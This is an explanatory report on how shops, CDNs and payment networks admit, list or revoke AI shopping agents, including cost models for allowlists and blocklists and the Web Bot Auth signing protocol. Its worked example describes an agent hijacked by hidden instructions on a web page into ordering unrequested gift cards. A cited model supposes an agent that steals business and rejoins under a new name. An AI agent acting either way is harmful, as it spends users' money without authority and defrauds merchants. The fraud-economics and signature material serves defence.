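# Allowlists, blocklists and revocation: deciding which AI agents may transact

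## What it means to admit or refuse an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying or booking, for a person or an organisation. Unlike a chatbot, it works in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes in three steps: the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome before it plans again. An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it and answers for it. Meta operates Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026, and OpenAI operates Dots, a similar product inside ChatGPT. Somebody who runs an open-source agent at home is an operator too.

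A relying party is a website, payment company or tool that decides whether to accept an agent's request. Reid and colleagues point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so each relying party has to decide for itself.

Those decisions already affect a lot of shopping. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, according to figures Mark Zuckerberg gave analysts in October (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it daily, shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase exceeds $200. Regular use is lower, with just over 3 million people prompting Muse at least once a week a few weeks after launch, according to internal data that The Information reviewed for *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers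 worldwide on December 2, 2026 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

### One purchase, and who can stop it

Suppose a user asks a Dot to buy a pair of running shoes and pay with ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. When the Dot opens the shop's website, its request often first reaches a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that receives a site's traffic and passes it on. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, recommends checking agents there, before they reach the shop's servers. If a request carries no valid proof of who sent it, the shop can have the CDN block it, challenge it, or let it through and log it.

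The shop is the next party that can refuse an agent, and it may do so as a matter of policy. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse while Shopify welcomed it. A shop may also refuse an agent by accident, because retailers have spent years tuning their defences against automated checkout, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) stops legitimate agents as well as malicious ones.

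If the Dot manages to fill a basket, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the payment network then creates a token, a stand-in for the card number with a separate expiry date and security code, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The network also controls which agents may transact, because Mastercard, Visa and American Express require agents to meet their programmes' rules first.

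The agent enters the token in the shop's ordinary card field. Many shops score orders for fraud at checkout, and OpenAI has warned that these systems may flag legitimate agent purchases. If the order passes, the shop's payment processor sends the token to the network, which exchanges it for the real card details, and the buyer's bank approves or declines the charge. The bank can also see from the token that an agent made the purchase, so Mastercard's guide bars agents from using a card that the customer has already stored with the shop. The documentation for AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, warns that banks may hold back approval while it is unsettled whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network is responsible for a wrong purchase.

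So the purchase goes through only if the CDN, the shop, the payment network, the fraud system and the bank all allow it. Even small error rates add up. In an invented example where each of the five passes 98 of every 100 legitimate purchases and their mistakes are independent, only about 90 in 100 get through. Real systems probably make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the loss. But a shop that admits agents can still lose their orders because a system it doesn't run blocks them.

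### Lists, credentials and revocation

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a blocklist as "a documented list of specific elements that are blocked, per policy decision". Its 2025 Digital Identity Guidelines define an allowlist the same way, with "allowed" in place of "blocked". Neither definition covers parties that are on no list, and how to treat them is the main question for agents. As used here, an allowlist admits the parties on it and refuses everyone else by default, while a blocklist refuses the parties on it and admits everyone else.

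One list can support two different policies, depending on how a shop treats agents that are not on it. The payment networks keep a registry, a published list of agents or operators that relying parties can consult, usually with the keys needed to recognise them. A shop that admits agents in the registry and blocks all other automated traffic is running an allowlist. If the shop instead lets unregistered agents through with some logging, the registry only speeds up admission for the agents it lists, and the shop needs some other basis for refusing any agent. The allowlist tends to produce false exclusions (refusing agents the shop should have admitted), while the more open policy tends to produce false admissions (accepting agents it should have refused).

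Allowlists and blocklists are useless if an agent can give a false name. Web software has long identified itself with the User-Agent header, a line of text that anyone can fake. Public-key signatures solve this. The operator generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and changing even one character makes the check fail. The public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature, so the operator can give it to every merchant without sharing a secret. *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* outlines Visa's scheme, in which the agent signs its request and the merchant checks the signature against the agent's public key.

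That check ties a request to a key, but the shop still has to learn whose key it is. It can learn this from a credential, a signed statement about an agent or its authority that a relying party can check. The issuer is the body that signs credentials and can withdraw them. (Payment companies also use "issuer" for the bank behind a card, which is a different role.) A shop that trusts one issuer can recognise thousands of agents it has never dealt with, but its decisions will also reflect that issuer's mistakes.

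A credential can describe the agent itself or what a user has let it do. In a delegation, a user gives an agent limited authority, such as permission to spend up to $150 on running shoes this week, or one agent gives limited authority to another. AP2 records such a grant as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), a paper that proposes a related protocol. When an agent passes part of its task to another, it should not pass on more authority than it was given.

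Many agents act as the user without any explicit delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, criticises this practice because a service cannot tell the agent from the person. If an agent logs in with its owner's password and sends no other identification, a shop that blocks the account also shuts out the customer.

Revocation means withdrawing a credential or delegation before it expires. It differs from a shop removing an agent from its own list, which affects the agent's access only at that shop. When an issuer revokes a credential, this affects only the relying parties that check whether it has been revoked. A relying party that cannot complete the check, perhaps because the issuer's server is down, must either accept the request anyway (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation and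 these checks, since a payment token that works only once, at one shop, leaves little to revoke after the sale.

### Four things a list can name

"Block that agent" is ambiguous. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated. The model is a poor list entry because many unrelated operators can run the same one and get different behaviour from it. The operator is a better entry because it is responsible for what happens. The four useful targets are therefore the operator, the agent software, one running instance of that software, and one user's delegation.

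Suppose Ana, a Muse user, sends her agent shopping. The agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and starts ordering gift cards she never asked for. The effect of revoking access depends heavily on who or what loses it.

| Removed | Who loses access | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegation | Ana's agent, for purchases under that grant | Other Muse users, and any of Ana's tasks that don't need the grant |
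| The running instance | The one copy that read the page | Ana's grant, which a fresh copy can use |
| The agent software | Every Muse user | Any other agents that Meta runs |
| The operator | Users of every agent that Meta runs | Other companies' agents |

*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer). Each instance therefore corresponds to one person, which makes the instance and the delegation look almost interchangeable here. But the remedies differ. If the malicious page corrupted only Ana's copy, replacing it fixes the problem and she keeps her agent. If her instructions were too broad, a fresh copy with the same grant may repeat the mistake.

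Faults in the software or its operator require removing more than one user's delegation. If every copy of the software is vulnerable to the same trick, cancelling Ana's delegation protects only Ana. If the operator is dishonest, it can respond to a ban on one product by launching another under a new name. The shop may not know which of these problems it faces, because it sees only a burst of gift-card orders.

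A shop may also be unable to block just one user or one running copy of an agent. In the example ChatGPT request in Mastercard's guide, the signature identifies ChatGPT but not the user or running copy that sent the request. A shop that has only this signature must either accept or refuse ChatGPT's agent for all users. The payment network can be more selective, because it issued the token for one person's card and can cancel that token alone.

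Inside companies, the identifiers are often coarser still. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If twelve agents share a key, cancelling it to stop one agent stops all twelve. Researchers are working on finer tools. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, VERA, which revokes a single link in a web of delegations. If two people have each authorised the same agent and one withdraws, the agent keeps its access through the other.

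### Identity, authority and conduct

A relying party has to find out who an agent is, what it may do, and whether it has behaved well. Security engineers call the first two authentication and authorisation. South treats authentication as groundwork for the service's real decision, which is whether this agent may take this action, for this person, at this moment. A genuine Muse may have no permission to spend Ana's money. An agent's authority can also change from one minute to the next while its identity stays the same.

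Admission checks tend to leave out an agent's past conduct. In *Trusted Agent Protocol*, Visa tells merchants to establish whether they recognise the agent, whether it acts for a specific authenticated user, and whether it carries that user's valid instructions to buy. These checks cover identity and authority, so an agent could pass all of them even if it had botched orders for the past month.

Certification is slightly better evidence of an agent's conduct. Before adding an agent to the registry, the payment networks look at how it confirms the customer's identity, handles card data, records what the customer asked for and protects privacy. This shows how the agent worked when it was examined. That evidence goes out of date because, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot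 guarantee what it will do. A signature alone is weaker evidence still, since a fraudster can generate a key pair as easily as anyone else. Mastercard's guide suggests full access for agents with a valid signature, but it also tells merchants to keep running fraud checks on those agents' purchases, which seems right.

An agent can lack a credential without having done anything wrong. People who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own behalf will have no credentials from the payment networks, and Mastercard tells merchants not to block these agents for that reason alone. It recommends the usual protections for online card payments instead, including 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment. But Mastercard also reports that agents typically fail a standard 3-D Secure challenge because they cannot complete it for the cardholder. Merchants can skip the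 challenge for a certified agent that they recognise. An honest but uncertified agent still faces it, and the sale may fail unless the agent's owner steps in or the merchant accepts the payment despite the failed challenge.

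## Which default costs less: a comparison of the two rules

When a shop turns away an honest agent, it loses the profit on a sale. When it serves a dishonest one, it may lose the goods and have to refund the payment. The better default depends on how often each mistake happens and what it costs.

Let q be the share of arriving agents that are bad, in the sense that the shop would refuse them if it knew what they were going to do. L is the average loss from admitting one of them, and G is the gain the shop gives up by refusing a good agent. Every rule admits some fraction m of the bad agents (the rate of false admission) and refuses some fraction f of the good ones (the rate of false exclusion). The expected cost per arrival is

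q·m·L + (1 − q)·f·G

The part before the plus sign is the cost of false admissions, and the part after it is the cost of false exclusions.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A shop loses $200 when it admits a bad agent and $5 when it refuses a good one. Its blocklist misses 30% of bad agents, because nobody has reported them yet, and wrongly refuses 0.5% of good ones. An allowlist would let in only 2% of bad agents, but it would also refuse 40% of good agents. For 10,000 arrivals, the costs are:

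| Share of bad agents | Rule | Bad agents admitted | Good agents refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Blocklist | 60 | 49 | $12,245 |
| 2% | Allowlist | 4 | 3,920 | $20,400 |
| 5% | Blocklist | 150 | 47.5 | $30,237.50 |
| 5% | Allowlist | 10 | 3,800 | $21,000 |

The blocklist is cheaper at 2%, and the allowlist is cheaper at 5%. The allowlist costs about the same in both cases because most of its cost comes from the honest customers it turns away, and their number barely changes.

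To find where the rules cost the same, write A for the allowlist and B for the blocklist, set the two costs equal and rearrange:

q/(1 − q) = G(fA − fB) / (L(mB − mA))

The left side is the odds that an arriving agent is bad. The right side is the extra honest business the allowlist loses divided by the extra fraud it stops. In the example, the right side is 1.975/56, or about 0.035, so the crossover is at q ≈ 3.4%.

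L and G affect the crossover only through their ratio. With G still at $5, the crossover would fall to about 0.35% if L were $2,000 and rise to 26% if L were $20. The allowlist's coverage also matters a lot. If the shop listed enough honest agents to cut its false exclusions from 40% to 10%, the allowlist would cost $5,700 at 2% fraud, less than half as much as the blocklist.

The closest real figures come from surveys of merchants about all online orders. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), which a Visa business co-sponsored, surveyed 1,278 merchant professionals and found an average fraud rate of 3.5% of orders, up from 3.0% a year earlier. Some of that rise may be due to the sample, which included more European and fewer North American merchants than the year before. Only 19% of merchants had a plan and systems for accepting payments from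 agents, so the figure mostly describes human shoppers.

The 3.5% figure is close to the example's crossover by coincidence. The choice of rule hardly matters near the crossover. At 3.5%, the two costs differ by only about $540 per 10,000 arrivals.

PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* reports that 47% of merchants think they wrongly decline up to 5% of legitimate orders. Raising the blocklist's false-exclusion rate from 0.5% to 5% lowers the crossover only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The allowlist's false-exclusion rate has a much larger effect, but these surveys don't measure it.

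Agents also make purchases far smaller than a pair of shoes. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million agent payments on blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. For payments that small, a check may cost more than the fraud it prevents, so the formula would also have to include the cost of checking.

### What the formula leaves out

An average loss calculated from a shop's records can miss rare disasters. Suppose one in every 10,000 admitted bad agents costs the shop $1 million. That adds $100 to L and lowers the crossover to 2.3%. But a shop that admits 60 bad agents per 10,000 arrivals would see its first such loss after about 1.7 million arrivals, on average. Until then, it would still estimate L at $200 from its records. If a loss of $1 million would bankrupt the shop, it should give that loss more weight than an average does.

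The formula counts only the shop's own costs. If each false exclusion also costs the agent's user $5 in wasted time, then at 5% fraud the allowlist costs the shop and its customers $40,000 together, while the blocklist costs them $30,475. Their combined crossover is about 6.6%, so between 3.4% and 6.6% fraud, the shop saves money by choosing the allowlist even though the blocklist costs less overall. Conversely, if a bank or the owner of a stolen card bears part of the fraud loss, the shop has too little reason to be strict.

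The formula also treats q, m and f as fixed, but fraudsters respond to the rule. Some will avoid a strict shop and go to a lenient one, which changes q for both. Others will look for ways around the rule, and a blocklist is easy to get around.

### Why cheap identities defeat blocklists

A blocklist can name only identities that somebody has already caught. Suppose a fraudster's agent buys goods with a stolen card. The cardholder notices weeks later, the bank reverses the payment, and the shop adds the agent to its blocklist. By then the fraudster has abandoned that identity for a new one, which the blocklist admits by default. Researchers call this tactic whitewashing.

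If an agent's identity is just a public key, a new one is essentially free, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). An account that needs a phone number costs a little more. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what dealers charge to get a fake account past the text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price worldwide was $0.08 for Shopify and $0.12 for Amazon. At $0.12, a thousand verifications cost $120, so a fraudster who made $200 from one of them would cover the cost of all thousand. Fraudsters have other expenses, such as stolen card numbers, and some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large dealer's service worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

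Governments can make identities more expensive. The average price of one across platforms was $4.93 in Japan and $0.26 in the US. The Cambridge researchers attribute the gap to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. But even the Japanese price is small compared with a $200 fraud.

When new identities are easy to get, the blocklist misses more fraudsters, which raises mB in the formula. If fraudsters change names so often that the example's blocklist misses 90% of them instead of 30%, its cost at 2% fraud rises from $12,245 to $36,245, and the crossover falls to 1.1%.

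One person can also run many identities at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that investigators could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is nearly 90 agents per person, although running many agents is not in itself fraud.

An allowlist doesn't solve this problem if anyone can join it. ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registries where anyone can list an agent and rate other people's agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined these registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026 and found 173,473 registrations. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions had created nearly half of the listed agents. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of agents had both a valid registration file and a declared service.

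The ratings were no more reliable. On the Base blockchain, adding one rating cost a median of $0.0027, and a single top rating was typically enough to lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as likely Sybils because their wallets shared a source of funds. This may overcount, since strangers' wallets can also share one. But a shop that admitted every agent with a high score would clearly have a high mA.

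To make ratings harder to fake, Ramji and colleagues rate a service provider by how its past payments connect it to sellers that the buyer already trusts. In their simulations, manipulating those ratings cost an attacker 20% of the buyers' total spending. But an honest newcomer with no payment history is also poorly connected to those sellers.

### Why honest newcomers pay

If fraudsters can return as newcomers, a shop can protect itself by treating all newcomers worse. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss this causes and proved that, when names are free, no other stable convention does much better.

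In the model, players from a large group meet in random pairs, and each player can cooperate or cheat in each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

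If names were permanent, players could easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who had just cheated, and cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. When new names are free, a player can cheat, gain the extra payoff of 1, and come back as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The group could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats. But in a large group somebody will soon cheat by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation would collapse.

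Making newcomers "pay their dues" works. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. If α is 0.1, the established player has to cheat in about 58% of these meetings. A cheat who returns under a new name can then expect to lose as much in dues as they gained by cheating.

The average payoff falls short of full cooperation by α/(2 − α), or about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average and 11% if they stay for five. Each player loses about half the value of one cooperative round over a lifetime, so the loss per round is greatest where players come and go quickly.

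The proof that nothing else does substantially better applies to large groups in which mistakes occasionally happen, and it rests on two ideas. First, established players must do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once. Second, the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players, because the established players then gain what the newcomers lose.

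This model doesn't fit shops and agents perfectly, because shops and their customers don't swap roles, and the behaviour of an agent hijacked by a malicious web page doesn't depend on its future business. But a shop has the same basic problem, since it can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning fraudster. Unless it has other evidence about them, it can lower m for newcomers only by raising f.

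The result also depends on participants being able to replace their names. Friedman and Resnick suggest that an intermediary could issue each person just one pseudonym per community, and sign it without seeing it. The person's real name would stay hidden, but they couldn't escape a bad record by taking a new pseudonym in that community. For AI agents, somebody would have to decide whether the limit of one applies to each user or to each operator.

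### Rules between the two defaults

A shop can also choose a policy between trusting unlisted agents fully and refusing them all. It can put them on probation, cap their spending, ask for a deposit, or require a place on the allowlist only for high-value actions. Each option changes different terms of the formula.

| Rule | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Lowers m, and lowers q if starting again costs more than a fraud earns | Raises f while honest newcomers prove themselves |
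| Spending cap | Lowers L | Raises f for orders above the cap |
| Deposit | Lowers q, and lowers L if the shop keeps the forfeited money | Raises f, because some honest operators won't pay |
| Allowlist for high-value actions | Lowers m where L is large | Raises f for those actions |

The difficulty with probation is deciding how harsh to make it. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes that file-sharing networks give newcomers the highest starting reputation at which a cheat would still lose more than it gained by leaving and rejoining. When rejoining takes almost no money or effort, that means treating newcomers nearly as badly as known offenders. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) warns that a low starting reputation also puts off legitimate newcomers.

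Fraudsters can also avoid probation by buying trusted accounts, so probation can't make a trusted identity cost more than a second-hand one. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes one site that sells Google Ads accounts with elevated trust for between £5 and €300, and another that sells TikTok accounts that have already passed a real-name check.

Even an agent that earned its own good record may be risky. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee on the business it handles, but could steal part of that business and start again under a new name. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both what the agent can steal now and what it would lose later by stealing.

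When reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if the share of business the agent can steal is worth more than all its future fees, and less tempting if it is worth less. In the simulations, the agent earns 6% and can steal 70%. If it values income one period ahead at 90% of income today, its future fees are worth 60% of current business, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. At 95%, they are worth 120%, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. Shops should therefore be wary of removing all limits on an agent just because it has behaved well so far.

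Spending caps provide such a limit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a budget ceiling for each tier of agents and suggests holding an agent's earnings in escrow until someone has verified its work. But a cap on each identity offers little protection when identities are easy to create, because a thousand new identities with a $50 limit each can take $50,000 in total.

A better cap applies to the total. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents one for agents that pay service providers. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the two sides, and the payment then reserves some of that capacity. Fake identities can't increase the trust that honest agents have extended to them by vouching for one another. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible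 loss stayed within its limit.

More simply, a shop could set one daily limit for all unlisted agents together, but fraudsters might use it up and leave nothing for honest newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick's argument also counts against caps in general. A cap prevents some honest trade, which is more wasteful than moving money from one party to another. Deposits avoid some of this waste, because an honest agent gets its money back.

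The operator still can't use the money while it is on deposit. *AgentCity* (2026) estimates that a deposit of $324,000 for a high-risk task costs about $89 a day in lost returns, and concludes that only operators with cheap capital could afford to take part. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a very large deposit might defeat its own purpose by making honest work unprofitable. Somebody also needs the authority to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. A non-refundable entry fee avoids that problem, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor but honest participants.

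Suppose the shop in the worked example keeps its blocklist and adds a $50 deposit, which operators forfeit after a fraud, and 10% of the honest operators it would otherwise admit refuse to pay. If the deposit deters no fraudsters, the shop's cost at 2% fraud rises from $12,245 to about $14,100. If it deters half of them, the cost falls to about $9,600. A deposit of this size is worthwhile only if it deters a good number of fraudsters.

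The remaining option is to use a stricter default where more money is at stake. European payment rules work a bit like this. Payment companies normally have to apply strong customer authentication, which means asking for two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. They can skip it for low-risk online card payments of up to €100 if their card fraud rate is at most 0.13%. For payments of up to €250, the rate has to be at most 0.06%, according to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator. A draft table from the EBA (2017) also lists a maximum of 0.01% for payments of up to €500.

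The same approach lowers the cost in the invented example. Suppose 80% of arriving agents want small orders, where L is $50 and G is $4. The other 20% want large orders, where L is $800 and G is $9. The averages are still $200 and $5, but the crossover is now about 10% for small orders and 1.6% for large ones. At 5% fraud, using a blocklist for small orders and an allowlist for large ones costs $14,592, compared with $21,000 for an allowlist throughout. At 2% fraud, the same split costs about $10,250, compared with $12,245 for a blocklist throughout.

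Fraudsters can undo this by splitting their orders. At 5% fraud, 100 bad agents try to place large orders. If each placed 16 small orders instead, the combined rule would cost $36,992, more than either simple rule did before. To prevent this, the shop would have to add up related orders, which requires knowing that they come from the same user or operator.

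## How an agent proves who it is

A shop has to recognise a returning agent to add up related orders or keep any list. Websites have traditionally identified software by the name it reports and the network address it connects from, but neither is good enough for a list.

The name an agent gives in the User-Agent header is easy to fake, and it also causes trouble for honest agents. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may work through an ordinary browser such as Chromium. The agent must then identify itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, but it also needs the shop to be able to tell it apart.

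A network (IP) address is harder to fake, because the shop's reply has to reach it. Some operators publish the address ranges that their agents use. But many agents run on rented cloud servers. Both the cloud company and the operator publish those addresses, and little connects either list to whoever is renting a given server. A shop that admits the whole range may also admit the cloud company's other customers. If the operator moves to new servers, the shop refuses an honest agent until somebody updates the list. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

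An operator could instead agree on a password with each shop. That works for a few shops, but an agent that visits any shop on the web would need thousands of passwords, and any shop could leak the one it held.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth uses the public-key signatures described earlier to let a shop recognise an agent it has never dealt with. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is standardising it. The CDN company Cloudflare already uses an earlier version.

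The operator first generates a key pair, which takes one command in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* instructions. It then publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website. Email has long had a similar system, DKIM, in which a domain publishes a key and signs its messages.

When the agent requests a page, it signs selected parts of the request and adds three headers. Here an agent from the invented operator agent.example asks for a page of running shoes. The example splits one long line and shortens the key fingerprint and the signature.

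```
GET /running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
    keyid="k7Qe...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mR4x...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The operator's website, where the shop can find the public key |
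| `@method`, `@authority`, `@path`, `signature-agent` | The parts that the agent signed: the type of request (GET, which fetches a page), the shop's domain, the page, and the operator's address |
| `created` | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970: noon UTC on December 5, 2026 |
| `expires` | The time when the signature stops being valid, here one minute later |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, for picking the right one from the directory |
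| `tag` | The purpose of the signature, always "web-bot-auth" |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The label `sig1` ties the three headers together, since a request can carry more than one signature.

If the shop has no recent copy of the operator's directory, it fetches one over an encrypted connection. It then picks the key that matches `keyid`, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the times. If somebody changed the request's path in transit, the rebuilt text is different and the check fails.

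Sometimes the shop can't finish the check, perhaps because the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as unverified rather than invalid, and considering that alongside whatever else the shop knows about the visitor.

The shop must also check that the key came from the address named in the request. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on their own website and visits the shop once, so the shop stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but names agent.example as the operator. If the shop looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to agent.example. The real operator couldn't detect or stop this, because the shop would never fetch the operator's directory.

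Fetching keys is risky because a stranger sending a request chooses which address the shop's server contacts. An attacker could point the server at the shop's internal systems or at an enormous file. Meunier and Major recommend blocking internal addresses and limiting the size and duration of each fetch.

### Copied signatures

Someone who copies a signed request may be able to send it again, which is called a replay. The draft standard requires the agent to sign the shop's domain, either separately or as part of the full address, so a dishonest shop can't reuse the signature at another shop. But if the agent signs only the domain and the operator's address, the signature is valid for any page, action or content at that shop until it expires.

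In the example, the agent also signed the request type and the path, which are optional, so a copy can only be used to load the same page for the rest of that minute. Meunier and Major recommend a signature lifetime of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests that a minute is often enough.

Even then, the signature doesn't protect the content of an order, such as the delivery address. To protect it, the agent has to add a digest (a short fingerprint of the content) and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A shop that takes orders from agents should probably require it.

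A shop can also ask for a nonce, a value that an agent uses only once, and refuse any request that repeats one. This can stop replays within the signature's lifetime, but all of the shop's servers must then share an up-to-date record of the nonces they have seen.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at the operator's address signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs that address, whether they are honest, or whether any user asked for the purchase. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want shops to recognise them.

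Web Bot Auth therefore helps allowlists more than blocklists. A fraudster can no longer get in just by giving the name of a listed agent, so the allowlist admits fewer impostors. But a fraudster on a blocklist can return with a new domain or with no signature at all. Most web requests are unsigned, so a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is honest, or even whether it is a bot.

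### The current drafts and the Signature Agent Card

The IETF working group is behind schedule. According to *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit the protocol for approval in April 2026, but the protocol's first official version is dated September 1.

In that version, an operator's identity is the address where it publishes its keys, rather than the key itself as in earlier drafts. An operator can therefore replace its keys without introducing itself to every shop again. Every signed request must now also include the Signature-Agent header, which has a new format that starts with a label such as `sig1`.

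Cloudflare's system rejects the new format and accepts only the older one. Under the September draft, agents are not supposed to send the older format, though shops may still accept it. An honest agent that follows the latest draft exactly will therefore fail Cloudflare's signature check. Cloudflare can still recognise some bots by other methods, but for now an agent may have to follow an outdated draft to prove its identity at many shops.

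A shop may also want to know what an agent is for and whom to contact about it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file for this, the Signature Agent Card. The card can include the agent's name, a contact address, the location of its keys, its purpose and how many requests to expect. It can also state whether a user triggers the agent's requests or the agent scans the web by itself, and whether it obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website bots may visit.

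The operator writes everything on the card. A valid card shows that whoever controls the address published it, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid software from treating its claims as proof of how the agent behaves. The operator of a crawler that copies a shop's whole catalogue could describe it as fetching pages for a user. The card has no field for a user's permission or a spending limit.

The card has changed a lot in 2026. It now builds on a file format from OAuth, the standard many apps use to access a user's accounts, so an operator that already publishes such a file can reuse it. The October 27 version lets an agent name its card directly in the Signature-Agent header and lets registries list key directories as well as cards. The card is still an individual proposal that the working group has not adopted. It also contains an outdated note saying that the main protocol prohibits naming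 a card in the header, which the protocol's September draft allows.

### Credentials for the user, the instance and the purchase

Web Bot Auth deliberately identifies only an agent's operator. The working group's charter excludes user authentication, and the draft doesn't define delegation. Extra signatures don't prove delegation either. If Alice's agent works through another company's remote browser, both can sign the request. The browser's signature can then prove that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

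*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving delegation with three linked tokens, which are small signed files. An ID token from a login provider identifies the user, and a second token describes the agent. The user then issues a delegation token that refers to the other two and limits what the agent may do. If Ana lets her agent spend up to $150 on running shoes this week, the shop can check who granted the permission, which agent received it, and whether the order is within the limits. The paper also suggests translating instructions in ordinary language into precise rules, but a person or a model has to decide how much money an instruction like "buy decent shoes" allows the agent to spend.

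A shop or investigator may need to find one running copy of an agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as its model. The ID would link to information about the instance and its system, such as safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They think IDs are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions.

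Verifiable credentials are a general format for signed claims. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them and gives each agent an identifier registered on a blockchain. An issuer checks a claim about the agent, such as what it can do, and signs it. To check the claim, another agent sends a nonce, a value used only once. The first agent signs the credential together with the nonce, which proves that it holds the right key now and isn't replaying an old message.

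Payment mandates are narrower. In the first version of AP2, which Google published in September 2025, a user who is present approves a specific basket and price by signing a cart mandate. A user who wants the agent to buy later, for example when tickets go on sale, signs an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent is involved.

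| Credential | What a valid check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | The user's key approved these limits for this agent | Whether the limits match what the user wanted, and who is directing the agent now |
| Instance ID | Which running copy made the request, if the ID comes with a signature | Whether the information linked to the ID is true and up to date |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer signed this claim about this agent | Whether the issuer checked properly, and whether the claim is still true |
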